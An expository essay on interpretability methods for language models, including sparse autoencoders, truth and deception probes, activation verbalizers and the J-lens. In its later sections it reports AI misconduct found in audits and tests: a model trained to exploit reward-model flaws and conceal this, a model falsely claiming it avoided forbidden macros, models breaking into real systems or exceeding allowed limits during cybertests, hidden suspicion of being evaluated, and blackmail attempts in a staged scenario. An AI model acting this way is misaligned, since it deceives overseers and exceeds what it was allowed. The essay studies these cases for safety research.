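Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that different sparse autoencoders find different categories. If they recovered the network's own categories, they should find the same ones. Small dictionaries lacked some features that larger ones contained. When the researchers trained another sparse autoencoder on a large dictionary's directions, many entries turned out to be combinations of simpler ones, such as an entry for Einstein thatJoined "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Similarly, (0.6, 0.8) in the example above is 0.6 of the first direction plus 0.8 of the second.

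Dictionaries of the same size can also differ. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from different random starting points. Dictionaries with about 131,000 entries shared only 30 percent of their features. Whether a network appears to have a category for Einstein therefore depends partly on the number of entries a researcher chooses and partly on chance. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing a size that suits the task, which resembles Egan's view that the choice of label depends on what the scientist wants to explain.

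These results are a problem for the strong feature hypothesis, the idea that everything a network computes consists of directions that each stand for one thing a person could name. The hypothesis implies that a large enough catalog of features would describe the network completely. But some directions may have a clear function and no good name. A direction might count how many times an internal procedure has run, which corresponds to nothing in the input or output text. A network's behavior may also reflect knowledge that no internal state represents. A chess program can choose a move because of a search through thousands of positions without representing the reason for that choice.

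The hypothesis also risks bringing back the homunculus. Saying that a network recognizes Arabic because it has an Arabic feature explains as little as saying that a frog catches flies because it has a clever prey-catcher. We still have to explain how the feature comes to respond to Arabic and what later layers do with it. This doesn't count against the weaker claim that many directions stand for things we can name, as the Othello network's do.

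### Tangled or misread?

Researchers adopted dictionaries because they thought neurons were too tangled to study directly. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026, argues that researchers had mostly misread the neurons. Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, had helped establish the opposite view through work on InceptionV1, an early image classifier. One of its neurons responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review report, says that Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that both share.

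Cammarata attributes most of InceptionV1's apparent entanglement to its architecture and to weak tools. After a few ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, at least 99 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. In a preliminary audit of a language model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations separately. About 90 percent of these had one main function, and about 7 percent had two related functions. A neuron's functions often look unrelated because its role broadens during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letter pair "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", in which "i" and "y" never appear side by side.

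A new name is only an improvement if it leads to new predictions. With enough effort, an interpreter can find something in common between almost any two things, so the V-shape explanation needs to be tested on V shapes that belong to neither cats nor cars. Cammarata's colleagues did test predictions in a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They had AI agents experiment on neurons in a newer Qwen model and write descriptions of them. A judge given only a description could tell passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95 percent accuracy. That comparison is fairly easy, because most random passages have nothing to do with a given neuron. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage.

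Arora, Wu and colleagues also support the case for neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that researchers can trace a language model's computations through about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features.

Some of the opposing evidence comes from InceptionV1 itself. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found that sparse autoencoders could split some neurons that respond to several different things into simpler parts. The autoencoders also revealed detectors for curves at angles that no single neuron seemed to cover, which would be surprising if neurons were the network's natural units.

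Other evidence concerns how many neurons a model needs at once. Tigges and colleagues found that they could set the weakest 92 percent of the activations they studied to zero while raising the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in error in 23 models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each word or word fragment rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. This makes a large model's output harder to explain completely, but it doesn't show that individual neurons are mislabeled. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center raised a similar concern about scale, writing that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models.

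Part of the dispute is about what counts as one meaning. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that occasionally has a separate role related to tornadoes, and they accept that some neurons have several meanings. Cammarata also says that the 90 percent figure depends on the threshold chosen. Suppose a neuron responds to both cats and cars because of a shared cause, such as a V shape. On the use view, it could still have two meanings if later layers combine its output with other signals and so treat cats and cars differently.

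### Probes for truth

The choice of label has practical consequences when a researcher wants to know whether a model is lying. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a direction that tracks truth without telling the probe which statements were true. They paired each question with both answers, for example "Is Paris in France? Yes" and "Is Paris in France? No". The probe gave each version a probability of being true, p(yes) and p(no), and they trained it to minimize

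(p(yes) + p(no) − 1)² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from settling on 0.5 for both. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. On average, the probes answered questions about 4 percentage points more accurately than the models did when asked directly.

In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can minimize the formula by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions instead of truth. Suppose each question about a film review mentions whether a character called Alice thinks the review is positive. A probe that gives 1 to Alice's answer and 0 to the other has a total penalty of 0, whether or not Alice is right. In the team's experiments, adding Alice's opinion often led the probes to track that opinion instead of the review's sentiment.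 Even ending some questions with "banana" and others with "shed" could produce a probe that sorted questions by the added word.

A direction labeled "true" could track what the model believes, what someone in the text believes, or some other prominent property. A language model may well track what characters believe, since that helps predict what they will say next. Training the probe on statements that people have marked true or false removes some of these possibilities, but true statements also tend to be widely believed and common in text. To separate truth from popularity and frequency, a researcher needs cases where they differ, such as popular misconceptions and obscure facts.

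Later probes face the same difficulty. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a linear probe to detect deception, using examples in which they had told a model to be honest or to lie about simple facts. They then tested it on more realistic cases, such as a model hiding insider trading. The probe flagged 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive responses, at a threshold that flagged 1 percent of ordinary chats. But it sometimes responded to text that was only about deception, so "deception" only roughly describes what it detects.

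In 2026, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that directions for factual truth in a model's activations can reverse during a conversation. Statements represented as factual at the start could be represented as false by the end, and vice versa, especially if they were relevant to a role the conversation had led the model to play. General facts unrelated to the conversation mostly kept their original status. One explanation is that the direction tracks what is true according to the current role. If so, labeling it "true" is like labeling the Othello direction "black", and a researcher could make either mistake by testing the truth probe with only one role or the color probe only on black's turns.

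## Can a language model translate another model's activations?

The labels discussed so far came from researchers or from language models that read the passages where a feature is active. Newer methods give the activation itself to a language model, called a verbalizer, which describes it in ordinary words. The model whose activations are described is called the target. A verbalizer is the closest thing in AI research to an actual homunculus, because it receives internal signals and interprets them using extensive knowledge of its own. Unlike an imagined observer, it can be tested by changing that knowledge and checking whether its descriptions change too.

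### Asking questions about an activation

A language model first converts each token of its input, a word or word fragment, into a list of numbers. To give it an activation from the target model, researchers put a placeholder token in the prompt and replace that token's numbers with the activation. They can then use the rest of the prompt to ask a question, such as what language the target's input is in. In 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues called models trained to answer such questions "activation oracles".

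Researchers can only train an oracle on activations for which they already know the right answer, which limits the training to situations they know how to set up. For example, a user tells a model to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics in its next reply. The researchers record the model's activations and train the oracle to answer that the assistant will engage the user with such paradoxes.

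The question can also suggest an answer. If a researcher asks whether the target represents the user as Russian, the oracle might answer yes because the question makes that seem likely. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that simple rewordings shifted their own oracles' scores by about 10 percent in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a reply to a question on bypassing electronic locks, its answer was a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

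### From activation to text and back

The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026, needs no questions or known answers. It consists of a verbalizer and a second language model, the reconstructor, which turns the verbalizer's text back into an activation. Both begin as copies of the target, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. Training repeats these steps:

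1. The target reads a text, and the researchers record its activation h at one token, usually about two-thirds of the way through the layers. They scale h to length 1.
2. The verbalizer receives h and writes a description z, of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor receives only z and produces its own list of numbers, R(z).
4. A program measures the squared distance between the two lists and adjusts both models to reduce it.

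The quantity to minimize is therefore

loss = average of |h − R(z)|²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to produce descriptions from which the reconstructor can closely approximate h.

The researchers report their results as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − loss / (average squared distance of h from the mean activation)

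Suppose activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean, and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15. The score is then 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Always guessing the mean activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1.

This process can't start with two plain copies of the target, because the verbalizer has never received a late-layer activation as input and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore gave snippets of text to another model, Claude Opus 4.5, and asked it to list the features a language model would use to predict what comes next, and what that model must be "thinking about" at the end of the snippet. They then trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's list from the target's activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the list. This brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning, with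 a penalty for changing the verbalizer's way of writing too much, then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Claude saw the text but never the activations, so its lists were guesses about what a model reading that text would represent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. Nothing in the loss requires a description to be true or even readable.

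### A Russian reply and a rhyming mouse

Anthropic used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One prompt that mentioned vodka got a reply in Russian. The verbalizer's output mentioned Russian at tokens before "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

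In five such conversations, each with a different language, the verbalizer mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the replies in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This doesn't prove that every description was accurate, but the descriptions led the researchers to a real fault that they could confirm without the verbalizer.

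A second test used the reconstructor to change the model's behavior. The prompt was the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Opus 4.6 normally ended the next line with "rabbit". At the line break between the two, the verbalizer's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited this description so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other to get a difference d. They then added d to the model's real activation at the line break:

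new h = h + α |h| d / |d|

Here α sets the strength of the edit. At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were garbled, such as one ending in "a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the edit might just have made that word more likely. A third test avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number in a prompt that also contained a formula rewarding even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the activation, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random edit of the same kind. The original behavior was fragile, though, and the researchers could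 not reliably reproduce it through the public version of the model.

### Invented details

The description in the poetry test also mentioned a heading, "Foolish poetry!", and a line about painting in a white jacket, neither of which was in the prompt. Such inventions are common. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the passage did not mention.

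Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, pick out the checkable claims about the text and judge whether each was true. For the Opus 4.6 verbalizer, 64 percent of claims about a text's general theme were judged true, compared with 28 percent of claims about a particular person or thing and 24 percent of claims about finer details. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout reinforcement learning.

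The researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and distrust the details. They give more weight to a claim that recurs at several neighboring tokens, since recurring claims were more often true. They also tried deleting one claim at a time and rerunning the reconstructor. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to show whether a given claim was true.

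All these checks test claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the text itself. Auditors are usually more interested in claims about the model, such as that it suspects it is being tested, and they have nothing equivalent to compare those with. Recurrence is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because neighboring activations come from almost the same text and could lead the verbalizer to repeat a mistake.

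### Carthage and the false start

If the descriptions depend on Claude's guesses, changing the guesses should change the descriptions. Other researchers tested this in 2026 by training natural language autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model with public weights. They used Anthropic's published code, but with 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. With ordinary guesses from Claude, their autoencoder explained 70% of the variance, slightly less than the 75% Anthropic reached on the same model.

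Their first two tests favor the method. In one, they imitated the Roman senator Cato by ending every guess with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The verbalizer learned to add the sentence too, but stopped completely within the first 100 of about 780 rounds of reinforcement learning. In the other, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the guesses, with comparisons to the city's merchants. Only 9 percent of descriptions mentioned Carthage after 100 rounds, and 0.6 percent after 200. The length limit probably explains both results, because remarks about Carthage were the same whatever the activation and so took up space without helping the reconstructor.

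For the third test, the researchers told Claude to make only false but related statements about each text. They then trained the autoencoder as before. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the resulting claims on 1,000 new texts. The researchers called claims that fit the text "plausible" rather than "true", because nobody knows what a true description of the activation would be.

| | Ordinary guesses | False guesses |
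|---|---|---|
| Variance explained before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained afterwards | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims afterwards | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning nearly closed the gap in reconstruction, but 99.3 percent of the claims from the false start were still implausible. It also made the ordinary verbalizer's claims less plausible.

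The researchers caution that they tested only one small, fairly old model with a small set of documents. Anthropic's verbalizer for Opus 4.6 was much more accurate than either of theirs, so their plausibility figures may not apply to large models. But the Opus 4.6 autoencoder explained only 0.61 of the variance, less than either of the small ones, so a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee true descriptions.

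### How a false description can work

The reconstructor needs descriptions that differ reliably from one activation to another. Suppose, in a much simplified case, that a target has the activation (1, 0) when it reads about flies and (0, 1) when it reads about leaves:

| Text | Activation | Description | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| About flies | (1, 0) | "This is about leaves" | (1, 0) |
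| About leaves | (0, 1) | "This is about flies" | (0, 1) |

The reconstruction is perfect even though every description is false, because the reconstructor has learned the same reversed code. Swapping "fly" and "leaf" in the table of a frog cell's responses likewise left the mutual information at 0.28 bits. Reconstruction shows that the words carry information about the activation, but it can't show that they have their ordinary meanings.

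Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the verbalizer was probably not encoding much information in its exact choice of words or their order. These tests don't rule out a reversed code, because the reconstructor in the table would still turn a French sentence about leaves into the activation for flies.

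Such a thorough reversal is unlikely to happen by chance, because both models start with ordinary English and learn from mostly sensible guesses. In the Qwen test, the researchers deliberately started the models with falsehoods, and training did little to correct these. The accuracy of the descriptions seems to depend heavily on the starting phase, when Claude guesses what a model would be thinking.

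The false descriptions may also have worked because they contained a little truth. Even when told to lie, Claude nearly always quoted the text's last word correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's ordinary guesses, which describes the end of the text, scored 0.67. Most of a description could therefore be wrong without making the reconstruction much worse. The false claims may also have helped, if Claude made different kinds of false claims about different kinds of text.

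### Whose knowledge is in the description?

A verbalizer can also go wrong by answering from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this with two older methods in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* Patchscopes inserts an activation into the prompt of a model with no special training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a verbalizer on questions and answers, much like an activation oracle. Li and colleagues call information "privileged" if researchers can get it from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs.

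They first repeated tests that earlier researchers had used to show that verbalizers work, such as naming a country's currency from the activations for a text about that country. They then gave an ordinary copy of the model the same questions and the original text, but no activations. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, LIT and the text-only copy both averaged 64 percent, and Patchscopes averaged 38 percent. Success on these tests therefore doesn't require reading anything the target model has added to the text.

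Next, they trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations. An ordinary Llama model answered the questions from these reconstructions about as well as LIT had from the activations. So a verbalizer could in effect recover what the target was reading and answer from its own knowledge.

To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues trained targets on biographies of 72 invented people. In the first version, the facts fit stereotypes about the names, so Mohammad Aziz came from Pakistan and liked cricket. In the second, they shuffled the facts, so he came from France and liked skiing. The verbalizer, which never saw the biographies, received activations from the sentence "My name is Mohammad Aziz" and had to name his country, favorite food and so on. The table gives LIT's results for the target trained on shuffled facts.

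| Question | Answers matching what the target had learned | Answers matching the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 3% | 94% |
| Food | 3% | 17% |
| Drink | 0% | 3% |
| Music | 6% | 49% |
| Sport | 8% | 36% |
| Board game | 1% | 42% |

The verbalizer may have recovered only the name and filled in the rest from stereotypes. But the target may have kept some of the same stereotypes from its earlier training. If its activations still linked the name Mohammad Aziz with Pakistan, the verbalizer could have decoded that link correctly. The target may also not have retrieved the new facts while processing a bare introduction.

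Another version of the experiment avoids the stereotypes by using invented names and places, such as Gravos Brixuna from Veloria. The target learned many of these facts, but both verbalizers scored zero, partly because a verbalizer that has never been trained on the word "Veloria" is unlikely to produce it. Li and colleagues then did the reverse and trained the verbalizer, but not the target, on facts about an invented world. LIT gave answers that matched those facts 12 to 45 percent of the time, depending on the question. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers. But the target had never learned any of the answers, so they must have come from the verbalizer.

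Accuracy was even lower across different kinds of model. Li and colleagues trained Ministral, a model from another developer, to describe Llama's activations in words. It scored 0 to 20 percent on the original tests, compared with 41 to 84 percent when Llama described its own activations. Given Llama's activations for a phrase about paella and the Balearic Islands, Ministral wrongly named Japan as the dish's country of origin.

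These experiments used small models and did not include natural language autoencoders, whose verbalizers start as copies of the target model. Starting from a copy reduces the mismatch between the two models' knowledge, but that makes it harder to tell which model's knowledge an answer came from.

### Audits and other independent evidence

An experiment with a deliberately misaligned model shows why the source matters. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional Oxford study of flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these flaws and conceal that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an AI agent to find the cause of the model's odd behavior. The agent could do this without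 the model's training data when it used a natural language autoencoder, but sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

Some descriptions even named the Oxford study. The autoencoder's training texts never mentioned it, but its verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained the knowledge. The verbalizer might have recognized a typical case of the behavior and supplied the explanation itself, in which case the descriptions would not show what the model was representing when it suggested chocolate. This matters little to an auditor looking for the cause, since the knowledge came from the misaligned model either way.

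One result suggests that the verbalizer didn't rely only on its weights. The researchers trained another autoencoder from the same misaligned model, but on activations from a later layer. Its descriptions mentioned particular quirks but not reward models. Earlier work with sparse autoencoders had also found features for flaws in reward models near the middle of the network but not in later layers. If the verbalizer had been drawing only on its weights, the choice of layer should have mattered much less.

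Another method supported a description in a simpler case. Opus 4.6 was given a sum whose answer was 491 and used a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492. It reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and relied on its own result. The researchers then traced how features affected the output and found that a feature for numbers ending in 91 had outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. This confirms what the description said about the calculation. The verbalizer had also mentioned deception when the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive, but the tracing does not test that interpretation.

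More generally, they found that features from sparse autoencoders usually agreed with the descriptions. Features tend to represent broad concepts, so this agreement mostly supports the descriptions' themes, which were already the more reliable part. The edits to the poem and the reward support the more specific claim that the reconstructor can turn a change in wording into a change in activation that later layers respond to appropriately. On a use theory, this is good evidence about the edited words but little evidence about the rest of the description. The poetry edit worked even though the description contained invented lines.

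The best evidence about unspoken thoughts comes from tests of whether Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being evaluated. The researchers had the verbalizer describe 50 randomly chosen tokens in each reply, and counted the replies where any description mentioned a test. These made up more than 5 percent of replies on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 evaluations the model never voiced a suspicion. In ordinary coding sessions the figure was 4 percent (2 of 50), and both sessions were about designing evaluations.

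A verbalizer could get such results by recovering the prompt and classifying it as a test itself. So the researchers also changed the activations directly, by adding or subtracting a direction associated with being tested. With the prompts unchanged, mentions of testing rose when they added the direction and fell when they subtracted it. This shows that the descriptions respond to something in the activations beyond the prompt. The number of mentions still doesn't measure how strongly the model suspects a test, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using it only for comparisons.

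### Reading a model's reasons after an incident

The accuracy of such descriptions matters more now that developers want to explain their models' behavior with internal evidence. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted toward present-day safety work, after years spent mainly trying to understand networks completely by breaking them into parts. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written output may reveal less. Another is the need to investigate misbehavior, which often requires knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

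Two of Anthropic's investigations involve questions of this kind. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, so it matters whether they represented the systems as real. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what the testers had allowed in 9 of 43 runs.

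An earlier audit relied on the verbalizer's description to explain why a model made a false statement. Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to complete a programming task without using macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer code. The model used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not. The script shows that the line is false, but the claim about motive came from the verbalizer, which described the line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task.

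A person or a language model might guess the same motive from the script alone. An investigator could check this by giving a copy of the model the script, but not the activations, and asking why the line is there. If the copy also answers that the line is meant to fool a grader, the verbalizer's description adds little evidence about the motive. A stronger test would remove from the activation whatever the verbalizer describes as an intention to mislead, then check whether the model still writes the false line.

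## Can a system read its own states?

A verbalizer's output may reflect its own knowledge, so a researcher might prefer to ask the model itself about its activations. Later layers in the model already read the activations of earlier ones. If some of that processing produces words, the model could report an internal state without containing a homunculus that looks at the state and understands it.

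### A direction for every word

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to look for the internal states that a model could put into words. For each token in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds a direction in a layer's activations that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later in the text.

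The lens is based on small changes. If raising one number in an activation by a tiny amount raises the score for "spider" by three times that amount, the slope is 3. The researchers computed the slopes between a layer's activation h and the final layer's activation at the same token and all later ones, then averaged them over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The model already has a fixed table, W, that turns a final activation into a score for every token. Each row of W × J is therefore the direction for one token. Apart from a rescaling step, multiplying an activation by that direction gives the token's score.

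Here is an invented case with only two numbers in the activation:

| | Slope of "spider" score, first number | Slope of "spider" score, second number |
|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Context 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Context 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 0 |

The direction for "spider" is (2, 0), so the activation (3, 4) gets a score of 2 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 6. The activation's second number matters in two of the contexts, but in opposite ways, so its effects cancel in the average. Averaging is meant to pick out a general readiness to output a word, rather than effects specific to one text.

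Sorting the scores gives a list of words for any activation. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lists from its middle layers included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In about the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly noise, and in the last few they just give the next word.

### Why J-space is not a subspace

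Gurnee and colleagues call the states that the lens can describe "J-space". An activation belongs to J-space only if it is a sum of positive amounts of a few token directions, usually no more than 25. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, corrects the many readers who took J-space to be a subspace, like a flat sheet within a room. Adding two members of a subspace always gives another member, but the sum of two activations in J-space can involve too many token directions to belong to it.

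If the only token directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each sum can use only one of them, then (2, 0) and (0, 3) belong to J-space, but their sum, (2, 3), does not. (−2, 0) is also excluded because it would need a negative amount of (1, 0). J-space in this example is a pair of rays from the origin, and with more directions per sum it becomes a collection of cones.

The number of directions must be limited because a vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, and sums of token directions could otherwise reproduce practically any activation. The researchers find an activation's J-space part by searching for the closest sum within the limit. For the activation (2, 3), that sum is (0, 3), which leaves a remainder of (2, 0). The J-space part accounts for 9 of the 13 units of squared length.

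In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space part never explained more than 10 percent of the variance after subtracting what the same number of random directions explained. J-space directions use the same units as everything else in the model, so this figure does not mean that a tenth of the model's dimensions or neurons are reserved for J-space.

### Tests of report and reasoning

The lens selects directions for their effect on words, so some link to the model's reports is built in. The experiments test how far that link goes. In one, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was high on the list. When the researchers replaced the "Soccer" component with an equally strong "Rugby" component, the model answered "Rugby". This result counts against the possibility, raised in Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language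 models* (2026), that J-space is like a scoreboard, which follows a game without affecting it.

In a stricter test, the researchers used directions they had found without the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" some concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space part of the resulting direction typically held only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. The researchers then repeated the naming test, swapping either the J-space part or the remainder at equal strength. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the remainder. The remainder's small effect disappeared when they stopped it from changing the J-space part in later layers.

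J-space also affects reasoning. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction while the model answered the question about legs changed the answer from 8 to 6. The "ant" direction was selected only for its effect on that word, but later layers also used it to work out a number. Across 90 questions with an unstated middle step, swapping J-space parts produced the matching new answer 61 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for swapping the remainders.

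Neel Nanda repeated some of the tests on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, for *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. Swapping concepts weakly shifted what the model reported in the expected direction. The multilingual tests worked, but the poetry and arithmetic tests failed, perhaps because of experimental error or because Qwen is a weaker model. In questions with a middle step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris have related directions, so swapping "France" partly swaps "Paris" too. This explanation is less likely for Sonnet 4.5, because swaps of the middle step took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swaps of the answer.

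### What the model can do without it

To see what J-space is needed for, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active token directions at every position across a band of layers. They kept the directions for any tokens the model was about to output, so that the removal would affect its reasoning more than its immediate output.

| Little or no change | Large drop |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a review is positive | Questions with an unstated middle step |
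| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Trivia questions without options |
| Copying an answer out of a passage | Summarizing and translating |
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable | Analogies, simple ciphers and sonnets |

With the heaviest removal, accuracy on the questions with a middle step fell almost to zero. On the other tasks in the right-hand column, the model did worse than an intact Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Accuracy on math problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

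In a more precise experiment, researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in J-space while the model read a question about a passage in Spanish. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Some of its circuits evidently got information about the language from outside J-space.

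Line length gave a similar result. To continue a text with regular line breaks, a model must track how many characters each line holds. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not change where it broke the line. When the researchers asked for the line's length, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. So a model can use information that is not in a form it can report, and a question can put the information into that form.

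### Whose words are they?

Unlike a probe, which starts with a researcher's label, the J-lens starts with the model's outputs and works backward through the later layers, so it labels a direction by how those layers use it. This makes it the closest of the methods so far to the view that use determines meaning. It would not label the neuron without an axon, because that neuron has no effect on later activity. But it measures only one kind of use, a direction's average effect on the model's words, and the line-length experiment shows that there are others.

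The words still come from people. Inside the model, a token is only a row in a table. A separate list, which engineers compiled from human text, pairs that row with the letters "spider", and a person reading the list supplies the meaning. The lens can give only tokens on this list, so it gives "black" for blackmail, which is not a single token in Sonnet 4.5's vocabulary, and "phot" for photosynthesis. In another of the invited commentaries, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues suggest that the model may have a single concept of a dog where the vocabulary has "Dog", "DOG" and "chien". It may also distinguish a dog that acts from a dog that is acted on, though the vocabulary has no separate tokens for these.

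Nanda's work on Qwen shows that what the lens can detect depends on the model's vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". Such tokens appeared in the lens at ambiguous points, for example at the end of a line of verse, before the model had settled on "song" or "poem". An English-based vocabulary might have no single token for the same state, so the lens would miss it.

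A list of words also doesn't show how the words relate to each other. When Sonnet 4.5 read a staged scenario that tempted it to blackmail an executive, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens. Removing a set of directions for words like these cut the share of replies in which the model said it was being tested from 71 to 3 percent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. This is consistent with the model having represented the scenario as fake. Nanda points out a more mundane possibility, that the edit mainly stopped the model from writing words like "test", and that their absence from its written reasoning changed what it did next.

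### Broadcasting to many readers

Gurnee and colleagues took the idea of a workspace from neuroscience. In 1988, the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the brain consists of many specialized processors that work in parallel and largely separately. According to his global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a limited shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all the processors. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who developed the theory further with Jean-Pierre Changeux, describe it in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They think the broadcasting depends on neurons with long axons, which are especially common in the prefrontal and parietal cortex.

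A workspace broadcasts its contents to many circuits that each do one limited job, so even if it resembles the Cartesian theater, it doesn't need a single viewer who understands everything. If "France" is in the workspace, one circuit can use it to find a capital and another to find a language, and neither has to represent what a country is. Dennett called this "fame in the brain". People become famous because many others know about them, and no official has to inspect them and declare them famous.

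To test for broadcasting, Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap in different kinds of question. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers to Beijing for the capital, Chinese for the language and Asia for the continent. Across 16 kinds of question, such swaps gave the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101. They worked best for countries and poorly for small numbers. So several circuits can read the same direction, but the swap often isn't enough to control the answer.

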